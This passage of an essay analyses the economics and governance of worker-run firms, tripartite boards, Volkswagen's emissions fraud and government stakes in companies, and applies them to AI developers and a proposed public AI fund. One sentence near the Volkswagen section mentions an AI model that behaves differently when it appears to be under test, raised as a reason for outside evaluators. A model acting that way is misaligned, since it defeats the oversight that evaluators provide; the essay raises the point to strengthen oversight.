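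One more worker would bring in about $62,000. An ordinary company that could hire at a wage of $50,000 would take that worker and keep hiring until it had about 156. But in the worker-run firm, a newcomer who brings in $62,000 and receives an equal share would lower everyone else's income. Even though demand for the product has risen, members would earn the most, about $78,000 each, if the firm shrank to 64 people.

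Ellerman (2018), in *On some alleged 'problems'*, dismisses this result as a pseudo-problem that persists because people want to find something wrong with workplace democracy. He has a good case about the firings. In the example, a workforce of 100 would have to expel 36 members to raise the income of the rest by about 4 percent, and they might all have to vote without knowing who would go. Few workforces would do that. The evidence for Ward's model is also limited.

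Turning away an applicant is much easier, however, because no colleague loses a job and the applicant has no vote. Yugoslavia's unemployment rose persistently, and many workers left for jobs in Western Europe. This fits the milder version of Ward's prediction but does not establish it, since a poor country with many people leaving farming could have had the same unemployment and emigration under ordinary companies.

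Members are reluctant to admit newcomers only when they must treat them as equals, as Yugoslav firms did. If a firm can hire people without making them members, its existing members don't lose income, and it can grow as fast as any other firm. An AI developer run by its staff could hire contractors to label its data without giving them a vote.

### The horizon problem

*Property Rights and the Behavior of the Firm in a Socialist State* (Furubotn and Pejovich, 1970) identifies a different problem, which concerns what members do with money they have already earned. They can take it home and put it in a savings account, where they can withdraw it whenever they like. If they leave it in the firm to buy equipment, it becomes social property. They share in the extra income while they work there, but they never get the original sum back.

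Suppose that a project costs $1 and adds r dollars a year to members' incomes, after the firm has paid to maintain the equipment. A member expects to leave after T years and could earn interest at a rate i in a savings account. The project is worth as much to that member as the savings account only if

r × [1 − (1 + i)^−T] / i = 1.

The left-hand side is the present value of receiving r each year for T years. Rearranging gives the lowest return that the member will accept:

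r = i / [1 − (1 + i)^−T].

The table uses an interest rate of 5 percent. Its last column gives the present value to one worker of leaving $1,000 in the firm to earn 10 percent a year.

| Years until the worker leaves | Lowest acceptable return | Value of $1,000 invested at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 percent | $433 |
| 10 | 13 percent | $772 |
| 20 | 8 percent | $1,246 |
| Never leaves | 5 percent | $2,000 |

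The project pays twice as much as a savings account, so it is a good investment for somebody who could hold it forever, but a worker with ten years left would lose money on it. The break-even point is a little over 14 years. If most members expect to leave sooner, they will vote to pay the money out as wages.

Workers in this calculation take a shorter view because their claim ends on the day they leave, not because they are impatient or careless. They discount the future at the same 5 percent as everyone else. *Why Has the Labor-Managed Firm Failed?*, an article in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that workers also cannot sell the claim. It reports Furubotn's later view that their horizon is probably even shorter than the time they expect to stay. This is plausible, since workers may not trust future councils to keep paying out the gains.

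The capital maintenance requirement makes the problem worse. Without it, workers could recover part of their money by letting the new machine wear out and paying themselves what they saved on repairs. The requirement protects equipment the firm already has, but because workers must hand the new machine over intact, it also discourages them from buying more with their own money.

### What Yugoslav firms did with other people's money

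Yugoslav firms tended to invest too much and relied heavily on bank loans to do so, although short time horizons alone should have led them to invest very little.

Loans change the calculation because workers do not have to give up any pay at the start. *The socialist labor-managed firm and bank-financed investment* (Furubotn, 1980) examines this case under the system of 1965 to 1971. The horizon problem then mostly affects where the money comes from. Workers who would never leave $1,000 of their own in the firm may let it borrow $1,000 from a bank if the project earns more than the annual payments.

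Borrowing is even more attractive when the loan is cheap. Suppose a bank lends a firm $100 at 10 percent interest while prices rise by 40 percent. A year later the firm repays $110, which buys only what about $79 did before. The firm has received a gift of about $21 from the bank or its depositors. Kraft and Vodopivec, in *How soft is the budget constraint for Yugoslav firms?*, looked for transfers of this kind in data on manufacturing firms from 1986. Few financial claims rose with inflation, so inflation moved wealth from creditors to debtors. These transfers were far larger than those made through taxes and subsidies, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere in Eastern Europe.

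One could blame Yugoslavia's investment record either on self-management or on a socialist economy in which firms did not expect to bear their own losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the second explanation. A firm that expects a rescue has what he called a soft budget constraint, and it will want to expand no matter who manages it.

Milica Uvalić tested the two explanations against each other in *Econometric tests of Yugoslav investment behaviour*, a chapter of her book *Investment and Property Rights in Yugoslavia*. She examined whether the variables in Furubotn and Pejovich's theory or those in Kornai's better explained firms' savings deposits, their total investment and the investment they paid for themselves. The last matters most for the horizon problem, because total investment can be high even when workers refuse to contribute. In the book as a whole, she sided with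 Kornai. Reforms since 1965 had not substantially changed how firms behaved, and she concluded that the fundamental problems were common to socialist economies and not specific to self-management.

That is a strong reason not to cite Yugoslavia as proof that workers ruin the firms they control, but it is weaker evidence that the horizon problem doesn't exist. When firms can borrow at a rate below inflation, even a company with permanent owners would do better to borrow than to use its own money. A fair test would need worker-run firms that paid market rates for loans and could not expect a bailout, and Yugoslavia had few of those.

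Borrowing can also reverse the horizon problem, so that members care too little about costs that fall after they leave. Suppose prices are stable and a firm borrows $100,000 at 5 percent, with the principal due in ten years. It buys a machine that adds $12,000 a year to the firm's income for ten years and is then worthless. This is a bad investment because that income is worth only about $93,000 today. But workers who leave just before the loan falls due share $7,000 a year after interest, and their successors must repay the $100,000.

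The capital maintenance rule would prevent this if someone enforced it, because the firm would have to set aside about $10,000 a year for the machine. High inflation weakens the rule, because if the accounts still record the machine at its old price, the firm can set aside the required amount and have far too little to replace it.

### Giving leavers their money back

The horizon problem depends on how a firm treats the money its members leave in it, which the firm can change. Dow (2018) argues in *The Labor-Managed Firm in the Long Run* that the problem arises only under particular conditions. Ellerman dismisses Ward's prediction but accepts that the horizon problem was real in Yugoslav firms, though he thinks it has a simple solution.

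His remedy is the internal capital account, which he sets out at more length in *The Democratic Worker Owned Firm* (1990). When a firm keeps part of its income, it records each member's portion as a debt to that member. The worker with ten years left now gets $100 a year from the project and the original $1,000 on leaving, which together are worth about $1,386 today, compared with $772 without the account. The lowest acceptable return falls to 5 percent, the same as for someone who never leaves.

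If many workers retire in a bad year, a firm with these accounts has to find the money just when it can least afford to. Paying out the oldest balances on a regular schedule keeps long-serving members from building up enormous claims, but the firm then needs new contributions to replace the money. *Self-financing in Labor-managed Firms (LMFs)* (2007) proposes that cooperatives issue bonds instead, which would suit members who plan to stay for different lengths of time. It also proposes restricting their use, because bonds bring risks of their own by allowing the firm's capital to rise and fall.

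At Mondragon, a large group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, each member has an individual capital account. The cooperative repays the account when the member leaves or retires, which gives members a reason to invest. The cooperative also keeps part of its surplus in collective reserves that no member can take away, which allow it to keep operating when a whole generation retires.

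The horizon problem still applies to whatever goes into the reserves. If half of a worker's $1,000 goes into the account and half into the reserves, the project is worth about $1,079 to someone leaving in ten years, which is just enough to win the vote. Reserves also give members a reason to keep newcomers out, because a smaller group can divide the income from the same capital. Economists have worried that this could gradually shrink a cooperative to nothing. Mondragon's growth suggests that the danger is avoidable, although it may have grown because its members wanted jobs for their children and neighbours, a motive that formulas for income per head leave out.

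Social ownership was therefore an extreme case, because it put all retained income into something like Mondragon's reserves and none into members' accounts. Ordinary companies are not a perfect standard either, since their managers sometimes retain profits that shareholders could invest better elsewhere.

### What tradable shares fix at an AI developer

Unlike Yugoslav workers, an AI developer's employees usually own shares that they can sell, at least at certain times. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on research that will earn nothing for ten years and $10 million a year from then on. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those profits are worth about $123 million today. If investors understand the project, the company's value should rise by about $23 million when they hear of it. An engineer who leaves the following year can sell her shares at the higher price, years before the profits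 arrive.

This works only as well as investors can judge the project. They may know little about confidential research, and the engineer then has to sell her shares at a price that doesn't reflect its value. She may therefore prefer work that produces an impressive model before she sells. Still, she can recover some of the long-term value, and the buyers of her shares will want the company to protect the rest.

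A developer whose staff controlled it without tradable shares would have a more serious problem. If most of the staff expected to stay for four years, they would want a return of 28 percent a year on any project with lasting benefits. They might buy computer chips that paid for themselves in three years, but they would be far less willing to fund safety research that paid off in fifteen, even if the company would eventually profit from it.

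Now suppose testing costs $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm to outsiders, in today's value. The company expects lawsuits to make it pay for a tenth of the harm. Testing would therefore save it $30 million, and the total value of its shares should fall by about $70 million if it tests. The engineer's departure date is irrelevant here, because she would lose money whether she sold her shares tomorrow or kept them for 40 years. Shareholders would gain from the test only if the company expected to pay for more than a third of the harm.

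A share price therefore reflects harm to non-members only as far as the company expects to pay for it. The Yugoslav rule on maintaining capital had a similar limitation. A firm could preserve the full value of its machinery and still poison the river beside it, because its accounts did not include the river.

Making shares easier to sell can therefore improve how a developer treats its own future without improving how it treats anyone else's. It could even leave outsiders worse off. If an early release would give a company a twenty-year lead over its rivals, employees who could not sell their shares might not care much about the later profits. Being able to sell would give them more reason to want the release, because today's share price would reflect those profits.

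Anyone who represents non-members needs a reason to care about the distant future that does not depend on the share price. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in that price, but they rely on one another for renewal every year. A trustee who wanted to stay might avoid a fight with the others over a risk that would not appear for a decade. The social attorney did not have that reason to avoid conflict, because the position was limited to a single eight-year term.

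## Boards shared among workers, the state and a third party

Yugoslavia's social attorney worked outside the firm and could ask a court to block its actions. Other reformers wanted a guardian of the public's interests to sit on the firm's board with workers and owners. A tripartite board divides its seats among three groups, usually workers, either the state or private owners, and either consumers or independent members.

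The third group usually served as either advocates or umpires. Advocates represent people whom the other directors leave out, such as railway passengers or electricity customers, while umpires do not represent anyone and decide when the other two groups disagree. An umpire can settle a dispute between a steel company's workers and owners over closing a mill. But if both sides agree to keep polluting a river because it saves money and jobs, an umpire has nothing to settle, and only an advocate for the people downstream has a clear reason to object.

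Reformers have divided the seats in very different ways:

| Board | Seats | Who chose the third group |
|---|---|---|
| American railways under the Plumb Plan (proposed 1919) | 5 employees, 5 managers, 5 for the public | The president |
| EDF, the French electricity company, after 1953 | 5 state, 5 staff, 3 experts, 2 standing for consumers | The government |
| German coal and steel companies since 1951 | 5 workers' side, 5 shareholders' side, 1 neutral | Both sides jointly, subject to a shareholder vote |
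| British companies under the Bullock Report (proposed 1977) | Equal numbers for workers and shareholders, plus a smaller group of independents | Both sides jointly |
| British Post Office, 1978–79 | 7 union members, 2 for consumers, plus managers and other independents | The minister |
| Volkswagen | 10 workers, 8 for other shareholders, 2 for the state of Lower Saxony | The state government |

### The Plumb Plan

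The American government ran the country's railways during the First World War. In 1919 Glenn Plumb, a lawyer for the railway unions, proposed that the government buy the railways from their owners with bonds and have a public corporation run them. The unions were enthusiastic. Frank Morrison, secretary of the American Federation of Labor, told a House committee that under the plan the railways would again exist for public service rather than profit, according to The Morning Oregonian's *Labor's Rail Bill Has Firm Backing* (1919). In a referendum, 306,720 of 308,186 railway workers voted to keep the railways under government control, according to Railroad Workers United, a present-day advocacy group.

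Critics doubted that the five public directors could protect the public. The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) predicted that employees would set their own hours and pay, and that taxpayers would cover the cost. Managers and employees together would have held ten of the fifteen seats, enough to set hours and pay whenever the two groups agreed.

The plan gave employees half of the profits, which would have restrained their pay demands a little. A pay rise of $10 million would have reduced profits by $10 million and the employees' share by $5 million, so they would still have gained $5 million. The fund for repaying the bonds would have lost the other $5 million. Passengers would have had better protection than taxpayers, because a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, would have kept control of fares and freight rates.

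The Commoner (1919) carried a different complaint, that about 20,000 managers would get as many directors as 2 million employees. But if seats were allocated by group size, the travelling public would have deserved nearly all of them. Equal thirds make sense only if each group has something distinct to contribute.

Congress never passed the bill, and in December President Woodrow Wilson called for the railways to return to private operation, according to the reference entry *Plumb Plan*. The plan required Congress to buy an entire industry, so its failure doesn't show whether the board, which never met, would have worked.

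### French nationalised companies

French trade unionists had a similar idea from about 1920. They wanted to nationalise industries without handing them to ministers, and proposed boards on which the state would defend the general interest beside representatives of producers and consumers. This idea shaped the boards of many of the companies France nationalised between 1944 and 1946. The difficulty was deciding whether a nationalised industry, such as mining, should belong to its workers or to ministers (Chevallier, 1979, *Les entreprises publiques en France*).

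Consumers were the weakest of the three groups on these boards from the start, because nobody could say exactly who they were. EDF's customers included households, factories, local councils and the state itself, which had little in common except wanting low prices. Households had no organisation to nominate candidates, so the government often appointed the consumers' representatives itself, as it did at EDF and Air France. Staff were much easier to represent because their unions could propose candidates.

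Consumer seats were also easy to take away. In 1953 the government made room on several boards for industrial and financial experts of its choosing. At EDF this left two seats for consumers, and both went to local authorities that had set up electricity distribution. Renault's founding decree of 1945 reserved two seats for motorists, but these were gone by 1970, when the company rearranged its board to include employee shareholders. EDF's new board of 2009 had no consumer representative. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 65786*, the deputy Jean-François Chossy asked the minister to reconsider.

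Even the state had trouble deciding what the general interest was. Chevallier finds it odd that several ministries each insisted on having their own representatives on the board to defend it. The finance ministry, for instance, might want higher electricity prices to reduce a deficit, while the industry ministry wanted lower prices for factories.

Meanwhile the boards lost power. The government often controlled prices and borrowing at the largest companies, and pay proposals had to go to a committee of ministries. Directors met occasionally, knew too little about the business and disagreed with one another, so they delegated much of their authority to the chairman or chief executive, whom the government could choose and dismiss. Renault's board formally proposed its own head, but ten of its 17 to 19 directors represented the state. Some planned boards were never set up. Finnegan (1954) found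 in *Ministerial Control of Electricité de France* that the 1946 nationalisation law promised self-governing regional electricity boards without saying who had to create them or by when.

The Atomic Energy Commission is the body in Chevallier's account that most resembles a frontier AI developer, because its technology had both military and civilian uses and could cause a disaster. Its governing committee had no seats for consumers or staff. Under a 1970 decree, the committee consisted mostly of senior officials, three people chosen by the defence minister and five scientific or industrial experts. A government that saw advanced AI mainly as a military asset might well set up the same kind of board.

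### The neutral member in German coal and steel

West Germany's coal and steel boards have lasted much longer. In 1951, the unions threatened a major strike after talks with employers failed. German History in Documents and Images' *Co-Determination Law* (1951) recounts how Chancellor Konrad Adenauer arranged a compromise in which workers got equal representation in coal and steel and the unions gave up their aim of extending it to the rest of industry. Equal sides can deadlock, so the usual board of eleven has a neutral member. The Spectator (1951) called this seat the most controversial point in the bill.

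The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951) bars anyone from serving as the neutral member if they work for the company, have a significant economic interest in it, or have worked for a union or employers' association in the past year. The other ten directors nominate a candidate by majority vote, with at least three votes from each side, and the shareholders' meeting then holds the election.

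If the ten cannot agree, or the shareholders reject their candidate, each side picks two people for a conciliation committee. The committee gives the shareholders three names. They can turn down all three only for important reasons, which they must state, and the committee can ask a court whether those reasons are good enough. If they are, the committee offers three more names. The shareholders can choose freely only if the court accepts their reasons a second time or the committee fails to make a proposal. The shareholders therefore have the final say, but exercising it is slow and difficult.

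The neutral member is also hard to remove. Only a court can do so, for good cause and at the request of at least three directors, and an unpopular vote is unlikely to count as good cause.

One of the five directors on each side must also meet the same conditions of independence. Under the Act, shareholders choose one of these two directors, and the unions' umbrella organisations propose the other. Coal and steel boards therefore have a neutral member to settle disputes between the two sides, but no director to represent the public. EBSCO's *Bundestag Passes Legislation on Codetermination* wrongly describes the two independent directors as representatives of the public, chosen by the government.

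The umpire seems to have worked. The German employers' federation (BDA) is critical of the arrangement, but acknowledges in *70 years of co-determination in the coal and steel industry* that a neutral third party decided issues on which the board could not agree. Such decisions were probably uncommon, since the boards rarely vote and nearly always decide unanimously, according to Le Moyne College's teaching notes, *III‑ Coal and Steel*.

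A neutral member can influence a board's decisions even when the votes are unanimous. Suppose the owners want to cut 1,000 jobs, the workers want to cut none, and everyone expects the neutral member to favour about 600. Neither side would gain much by rejecting an offer close to 600, so they would probably agree on a number near that without needing the neutral member to break a tie. But the two sides might also have agreed without a neutral member, because a strike would cost them both a great deal, so the record of unanimous votes is only moderate evidence that the seat made the difference.

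The coal and steel law also lets workers veto the appointment of the executive in charge of labour matters. The Le Moyne notes report that these labour directors have nevertheless often bargained vigorously against unions. The job influenced their behaviour at least as much as the people who approved their appointment did.

Owners have not welcomed the system, and companies have tried to escape it by merging or moving activities into subsidiaries. The Act slows this by continuing to apply for six consecutive years after a company stops meeting its conditions.

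### The Bullock Report and the Post Office

Britain came close to trying something similar in the 1970s. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, wanted workers on company boards. It pointed out in *Industrial Democracy* (1979) that British law required directors to act in shareholders' best interests, which it thought effectively ruled out workers' representatives. The government appointed a committee under the historian Alan Bullock, which reported in January 1977.

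The committee's majority proposed a 2X + Y formula for the boards of companies with at least 2,000 employees. Shareholders would choose X directors, and workers would choose another X through their unions. Those two groups would then jointly choose Y independent directors. Y had to be an odd number greater than one and less than a third of the board. With four directors on each side and three independents, for example, either side would need at least two of the independents to win a vote that divided the board. The independents were meant to bring outside experience and break deadlocks, but they were not advocates for consumers or the wider public.

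Parliament never enacted the proposal. Most employers opposed it, and the committee's own industrialists refused to sign the majority report. The unions were divided, partly because some feared that sitting on boards would weaken their ability to bargain with those boards. Eccles (1977), in *Industrial Democracy and Organizational Change*, warned that worker directors would cause more problems for unions than for managers and called the idea a "poisoned chalice". The government published a milder plan in May 1978.

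Worker directors had also been part of a broader bargain in which unions were to restrain pay. When ministers asked for pay rises to be kept to 5 percent while prices were climbing much faster, union leaders could not secure that restraint. History & Policy (2010) argues that the government then had no interest in pursuing such a controversial reform. Strikes spread during the winter of 1978–79, and the Conservatives won the election that followed. *Unions on the Board* (Batstone, Ferner and Terry, 1983) found that the arguments over Bullock still shaped the views of parties, employers and unions several years later.

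The Post Office began a trial of worker directors in January 1978, when the industry secretary, Eric Varley, appointed seven union representatives and two consumer representatives to its main board for two years. The Liberal Party had insisted on the consumer members. The appointments lapsed on December 31, 1979, after Varley's Conservative successor, Sir Keith Joseph, told Parliament that the two sides disagreed about continuing. The unions wanted to carry on, but the management and a majority of the independent members did not (Hansard, 1979).

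People disagreed about how well the board had worked. According to Hansard, researchers at Warwick University had monitored the experiment at the request of both the Post Office and its unions. Two Labour MPs said the researchers' report was highly critical of management's attitude, and one added that it praised the unions' constructive role, though both MPs had reasons to quote the passages that suited them. Joseph, the minister, was ending the experiment before he had read the report.

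The consumer members lost their seats because of a quarrel between managers and unions. When MPs asked why they could not stay, Joseph replied that the whole board existed to serve consumers. He said he would consider appointing new consumer representatives, but thought that "we distort the purpose of boards of management" by assuming that consumers need their own. The Post Office had a monopoly on letters, so this view fits it less well than it would a company that has to win its customers. Joseph also admitted that the service had got worse, and one Labour MP complained that mail due by Saturday regularly reached his home on Monday.

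### Volkswagen and the emissions fraud

Volkswagen's worker and state directors have had plenty of power, unlike the Plumb Plan's public directors, who never took office, and France's consumer directors, who had little. Employees elect half of the company's twenty-member supervisory board. Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, appoints two more directors, normally the state premier and another minister. Together, the worker and state directors can outvote the Porsche and Piëch families, who control most of the shareholder votes. A special law also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the worker directors can block such a decision on their own.

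Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software limited nitrogen oxide emissions during the test but allowed far more on the road, in some American cars up to 40 times the legal limit. These gases contribute to lung disease and early deaths. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the high emissions in road tests in 2013 and published their results in May 2014. American regulators then questioned the company for more than a year before it admitted the deception in September 2015.

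No court has found that a worker or state director knew about the software before then. Olaf Lies, the state's economy minister and one of its two directors, told the BBC that month that the board had found out only at its last meeting, shortly before the media did. Ferdinand Piëch, the board's former chairman, later alleged that he had told several colleagues about trouble in the United States months earlier, including Stephan Weil, the state premier, and two leading worker representatives, Bernd Osterloh and Berthold Huber. All three denied it. Piëch had lost a power struggle to these colleagues, so his allegation needs independent evidence.

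Volkswagen's worker and state directors had enough power to save the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, when Piëch turned against him in April 2015. Weil and the worker representatives on the board's steering committee sided with Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Huber, the union leader who had praised worker directors at Siemens for protecting the company's long-term future, became acting chairman. Five months later the emissions scandal broke and Winterkorn resigned too. The worker and state directors apparently did not have enough information to know what his engineers had done.

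The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. If legal emissions controls would have cost an extra €300 per car, the total for all 11 million cars would have been €3.3 billion. On those figures, a director who knew of the fraud and cared only about the company's finances and jobs should have opposed it if the chance of getting caught was above about 11 percent. The interests of workers and of people breathing the fumes were therefore aligned in this case, provided the directors thought discovery was reasonably likely.

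If Volkswagen had put the chance of being caught at 5 percent, cheating on emissions tests would have looked profitable. The gain would have gone to shareholders, employees and a state that relied on the company for jobs and taxes, while much of the harm would have fallen on people in other countries, such as children with asthma in Los Angeles. Neither the workers nor the voters of Lower Saxony had elected anyone to represent those people.

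The state also found it hard to keep its distance from Volkswagen. Before Weil addressed the state parliament about the scandal in October 2015, his office let the company check a draft of his speech. He said this was to avoid factual and legal mistakes, which is plausible, since a careless remark could have been expensive in American courts. But it is odd for an overseer to let a company check a speech about its own scandal. In 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion, which went to Lower Saxony. The state owned about 12 percent of the company, so its share of the loss was roughly €120 million, far less than it received from the fine.

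Worker directors can also become too close to executives. In 2007 a German court convicted Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's former head of personnel, over secret bonuses for Klaus Volkert, who led the company's works council and sat on its supervisory board. A large, well-organised workforce had elected Volkert, but this did not keep him independent.

### Two explanations for weak seats

Consumer seats may have failed because consumers had no organisation to choose, instruct or remove their representatives, or because ministers and managers made the important decisions elsewhere, leaving ordinary directors with little power. Both were true in France, but French staff directors had strong unions behind them and still gained little real say in management, so organisation was not enough when the board had so little to decide.

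How well a group was organised helps to explain whether it kept its seats. When the French government wanted room for its experts in 1953, it took seats from EDF's consumers, who could not easily strike, and left the staff with five. But at the Post Office, the unions were organised nationwide and wanted to continue, and they still lost their seats when the consumers did. An organised group can lose its seats if the law lets a minister and the managers end the arrangement.

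At Volkswagen, workers and the state could choose and replace their directors, whose votes could decide who ran the company. Those directors focused on jobs and factories, as the people who chose them wanted. Better organisation would therefore make a consumer director more loyal to consumers, but not more concerned with anyone else.

The neutral member on German coal and steel boards has no constituency, yet appears to work reasonably well as an umpire. An umpire needs the trust of both sides and protection from dismissal, which German law provides. An advocate also needs someone outside the boardroom who will notice a bad vote and complain.

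### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could fairly easily adopt the method of choosing the neutral member. Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees, and the company picked the first ones. A developer could instead require a candidate to win support from both staff-elected and shareholder-elected directors, with a court or arbitrator to settle a deadlock. It could also adopt the German ban on significant economic interests and the rule that only a court can remove the neutral member.

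A neutral member would be useful when staff and investors disagreed. If engineers wanted three more months of testing and investors wanted to release the model now, the neutral member could read the test results, hear both sides and decide. But staff who own shares often want the same thing as investors. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees and its largest investor both wanted Sam Altman back. If staff and investors had held the other ten seats on a German coal and steel board, the neutral member could have opposed them but would have lost by ten votes to one.

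The German procedure would also have to be much faster. A conciliation committee has a month to propose its first three names, and a court case could take much longer. Steelworks take years to build or close, so a board seat left vacant for a few months may not matter much, but an AI developer could train and release a model in that time. The developer would need a substitute neutral member who could step in at once, or a rule that a tied board must delay the release.

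Volkswagen's experience suggests that a public director should be able to order tests from people outside the company. University researchers measured the emissions that the supervisory board had missed by testing cars on ordinary roads. An outside evaluator could similarly check whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, and report directly to the director. However, the evaluator would need access to the model, whereas the university researchers only needed to obtain some cars.

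A seat for an AI developer's users would probably repeat the French problem. Users range from schoolchildren to banks and armies, and no organisation speaks for all of them. Most would want better models at lower prices, just as EDF's customers wanted cheap electricity. Their director might effectively oppose a price rise or a careless use of personal data, but could easily vote with the investors to release a model rather than delay it six months for more safety tests.

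## Government directors and public shareholdings

A government can at least claim to speak for all its citizens, whereas an AI developer's users have no organisation that could speak for all of them. A government has three ways of influencing a company from the inside. It can appoint a director, who votes on board decisions but can be outvoted. It can hold a golden share, which has little economic value but lets the government veto certain decisions, such as closing a factory. Or it can own ordinary shares, which give it part of the profits and, if they carry votes, a say in choosing the board.

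News reports tend to call all of these "stakes", but they do different things. A government director earns the public no money. A golden share lets a government block a sale but not require a company to test its models. Non-voting shares could make every citizen richer, but they would give the public no control over what the company releases.

### Directors appointed by American presidents

In the 1860s, Congress gave the Union Pacific land and lent it government bonds to build part of the first transcontinental railway. In return, the US president appointed some of the company's directors, two at first and five out of twenty from 1864. These government directors could not own the railway's stock, at least one had to sit on every committee, and they reported to the Secretary of the Interior. On paper, they gave the public stronger representation than many modern proposals would.

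Meanwhile, the railway's leading shareholders also controlled a construction company, the Crédit Mobilier, and had the railway pay it far more than the work cost. If a mile of track cost $30,000 to build and the railway paid $50,000, the insiders kept the other $20,000. The railway and its lenders, including the government, bore the loss. Oakes Ames, a congressman and one of the insiders, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress for much less than the shares were worth.

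A newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872, and the House of Representatives censured Ames and another congressman, James Brooks, the following year. Brooks was also one of the Union Pacific's government directors. The legal rule against conflicts of interest forbade him to own shares in the railway but not in the Crédit Mobilier, so he had taken shares in the Crédit Mobilier in his son-in-law's name. Even if all five government directors had been honest, they would have had only five of the board's twenty votes.

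Congress created Comsat in 1962 as a private company to run commercial communications satellites. It had fifteen directors. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. But Congress did not specify in the law whose interests the president's appointees should protect. They could reasonably have thought their job was to protect telephone customers, to serve American foreign policy, or to act like any other director. Comsat avoided a scandal like the Crédit Mobilier, but the appointees' votes did not decide any well-known board decision.

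Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders, which frees the lenders to make more of them. After it became a shareholder-owned company in 1968, the president appointed five of its directors for terms of about a year. In 2004, when the board had 18 members, Fannie Mae's regulator found that the company had broken accounting rules. Fannie Mae later reduced its reported past profits by $6.3 billion and paid a $400 million penalty. The directors elected by shareholders had missed the problem too, so the failure was not unique to the president's appointees. Still, a director who might leave in a year has little chance to master the accounts of such a large financial company.

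President George W. Bush stopped filling the five seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008. Two months later, the government took control of the company to prevent its collapse, and the public paid for the rescue.

### A veto over steel and a silent share of Intel

The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the share lets the government veto some corporate decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad and closing plants before certain dates.

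Within months, the government changed a company decision by threatening to use the golden share's veto. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said President Trump would use the golden share to block it. But the threat helped steelworkers in an American town, who can vote now. The power is also closely tied to the current administration, because the terms let Trump exercise the veto for as long as he is president, with the Treasury and Commerce departments taking over afterwards.

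In 2021, a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary holds licences for the Chinese video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The fund appointed Wu Shugang, an official from China's internet regulator. The other two directors could outvote him, but they knew that his former colleagues could suspend their apps. He could probably represent the state effectively, but it is much more doubtful that he represented the public, since the Chinese government also controls what the public may read and watch on those apps.

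The US government has far more money at stake in Intel but much less say. In August 2025, it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, and the rest from a defence programme. The purchase needed no new appropriation from Congress and made the government Intel's largest shareholder, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* notes. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

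The government's stake in Intel has been a very good investment. Its value reached $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But the stake does very little to represent the public, because the government, Intel's largest shareholder, has promised to agree with the people it might be expected to supervise.

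Governments can also influence a company's leadership without owning shares in it. In November 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that the board allegedly reversed its decision under intense lobbying from the White House. The government owned no stake in Nvidia, but it decides where the company may sell its most advanced chips, which would give any board a good reason to consider its wishes.

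### How the Sanders bill would create a public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger public shareholding in June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, an unnumbered U.S. Senate bill, would give a public fund a 50% stake in every large AI company, with voting rights.

The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses. These businesses include developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, running AI data centres, making chips for them and building advanced robots. A company that has never trained a model could therefore owe the fund half its shares. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, and the fund would take half of the AI company only.

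A company would pay by issuing new shares. If it has 100 shares and issues N more to the fund, the fund will own half when

N / (100 + N) = 1/2,

which gives N = 100. Nobody loses any shares, but someone who owned ten out of 100 now owns ten out of 200. If the company was worth $1 trillion, each share falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. The company itself keeps all its cash, computers and staff.

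Raising money later would be more expensive, because whenever a company issued more shares, including to its employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. Private investors provide all the money, but the fund receives half of what the data centre adds to the company's value. The existing private shareholders gain only if the data centre adds more than $20 billion. A profitable company could avoid this problem by reinvesting its profits, since the fund would then bear half the cost, but a young developer that depended on new investors could not. The bill might therefore slow data centre construction even if the public's directors never voted against a project.

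The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent, and the fund would have 50 percent. Read literally, the bill would also make Anthropic issue the fund a second Class T share, the kind the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect most of the board. If the trustees and the fund then backed different candidates, their votes would tie, and the sitting directors would generally stay.

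### Who would vote the public's shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose each of its seven members from a congressional leader's list and appoint them with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for the chair and for the members covering labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would write the lists for the vice-chair and for the members with experience in fund management and privacy.

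The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* calls these lists bipartisan, but the bill offers only limited assurance of that. It limits any party to four of the seven commissioners and requires the leaders to consult senior members of both parties on five of the lists, but the leaders make the final decision and can make a list as short as they like. If one party held both chambers and the presidency, it could choose every commissioner, although at least three would have to come from outside the party.

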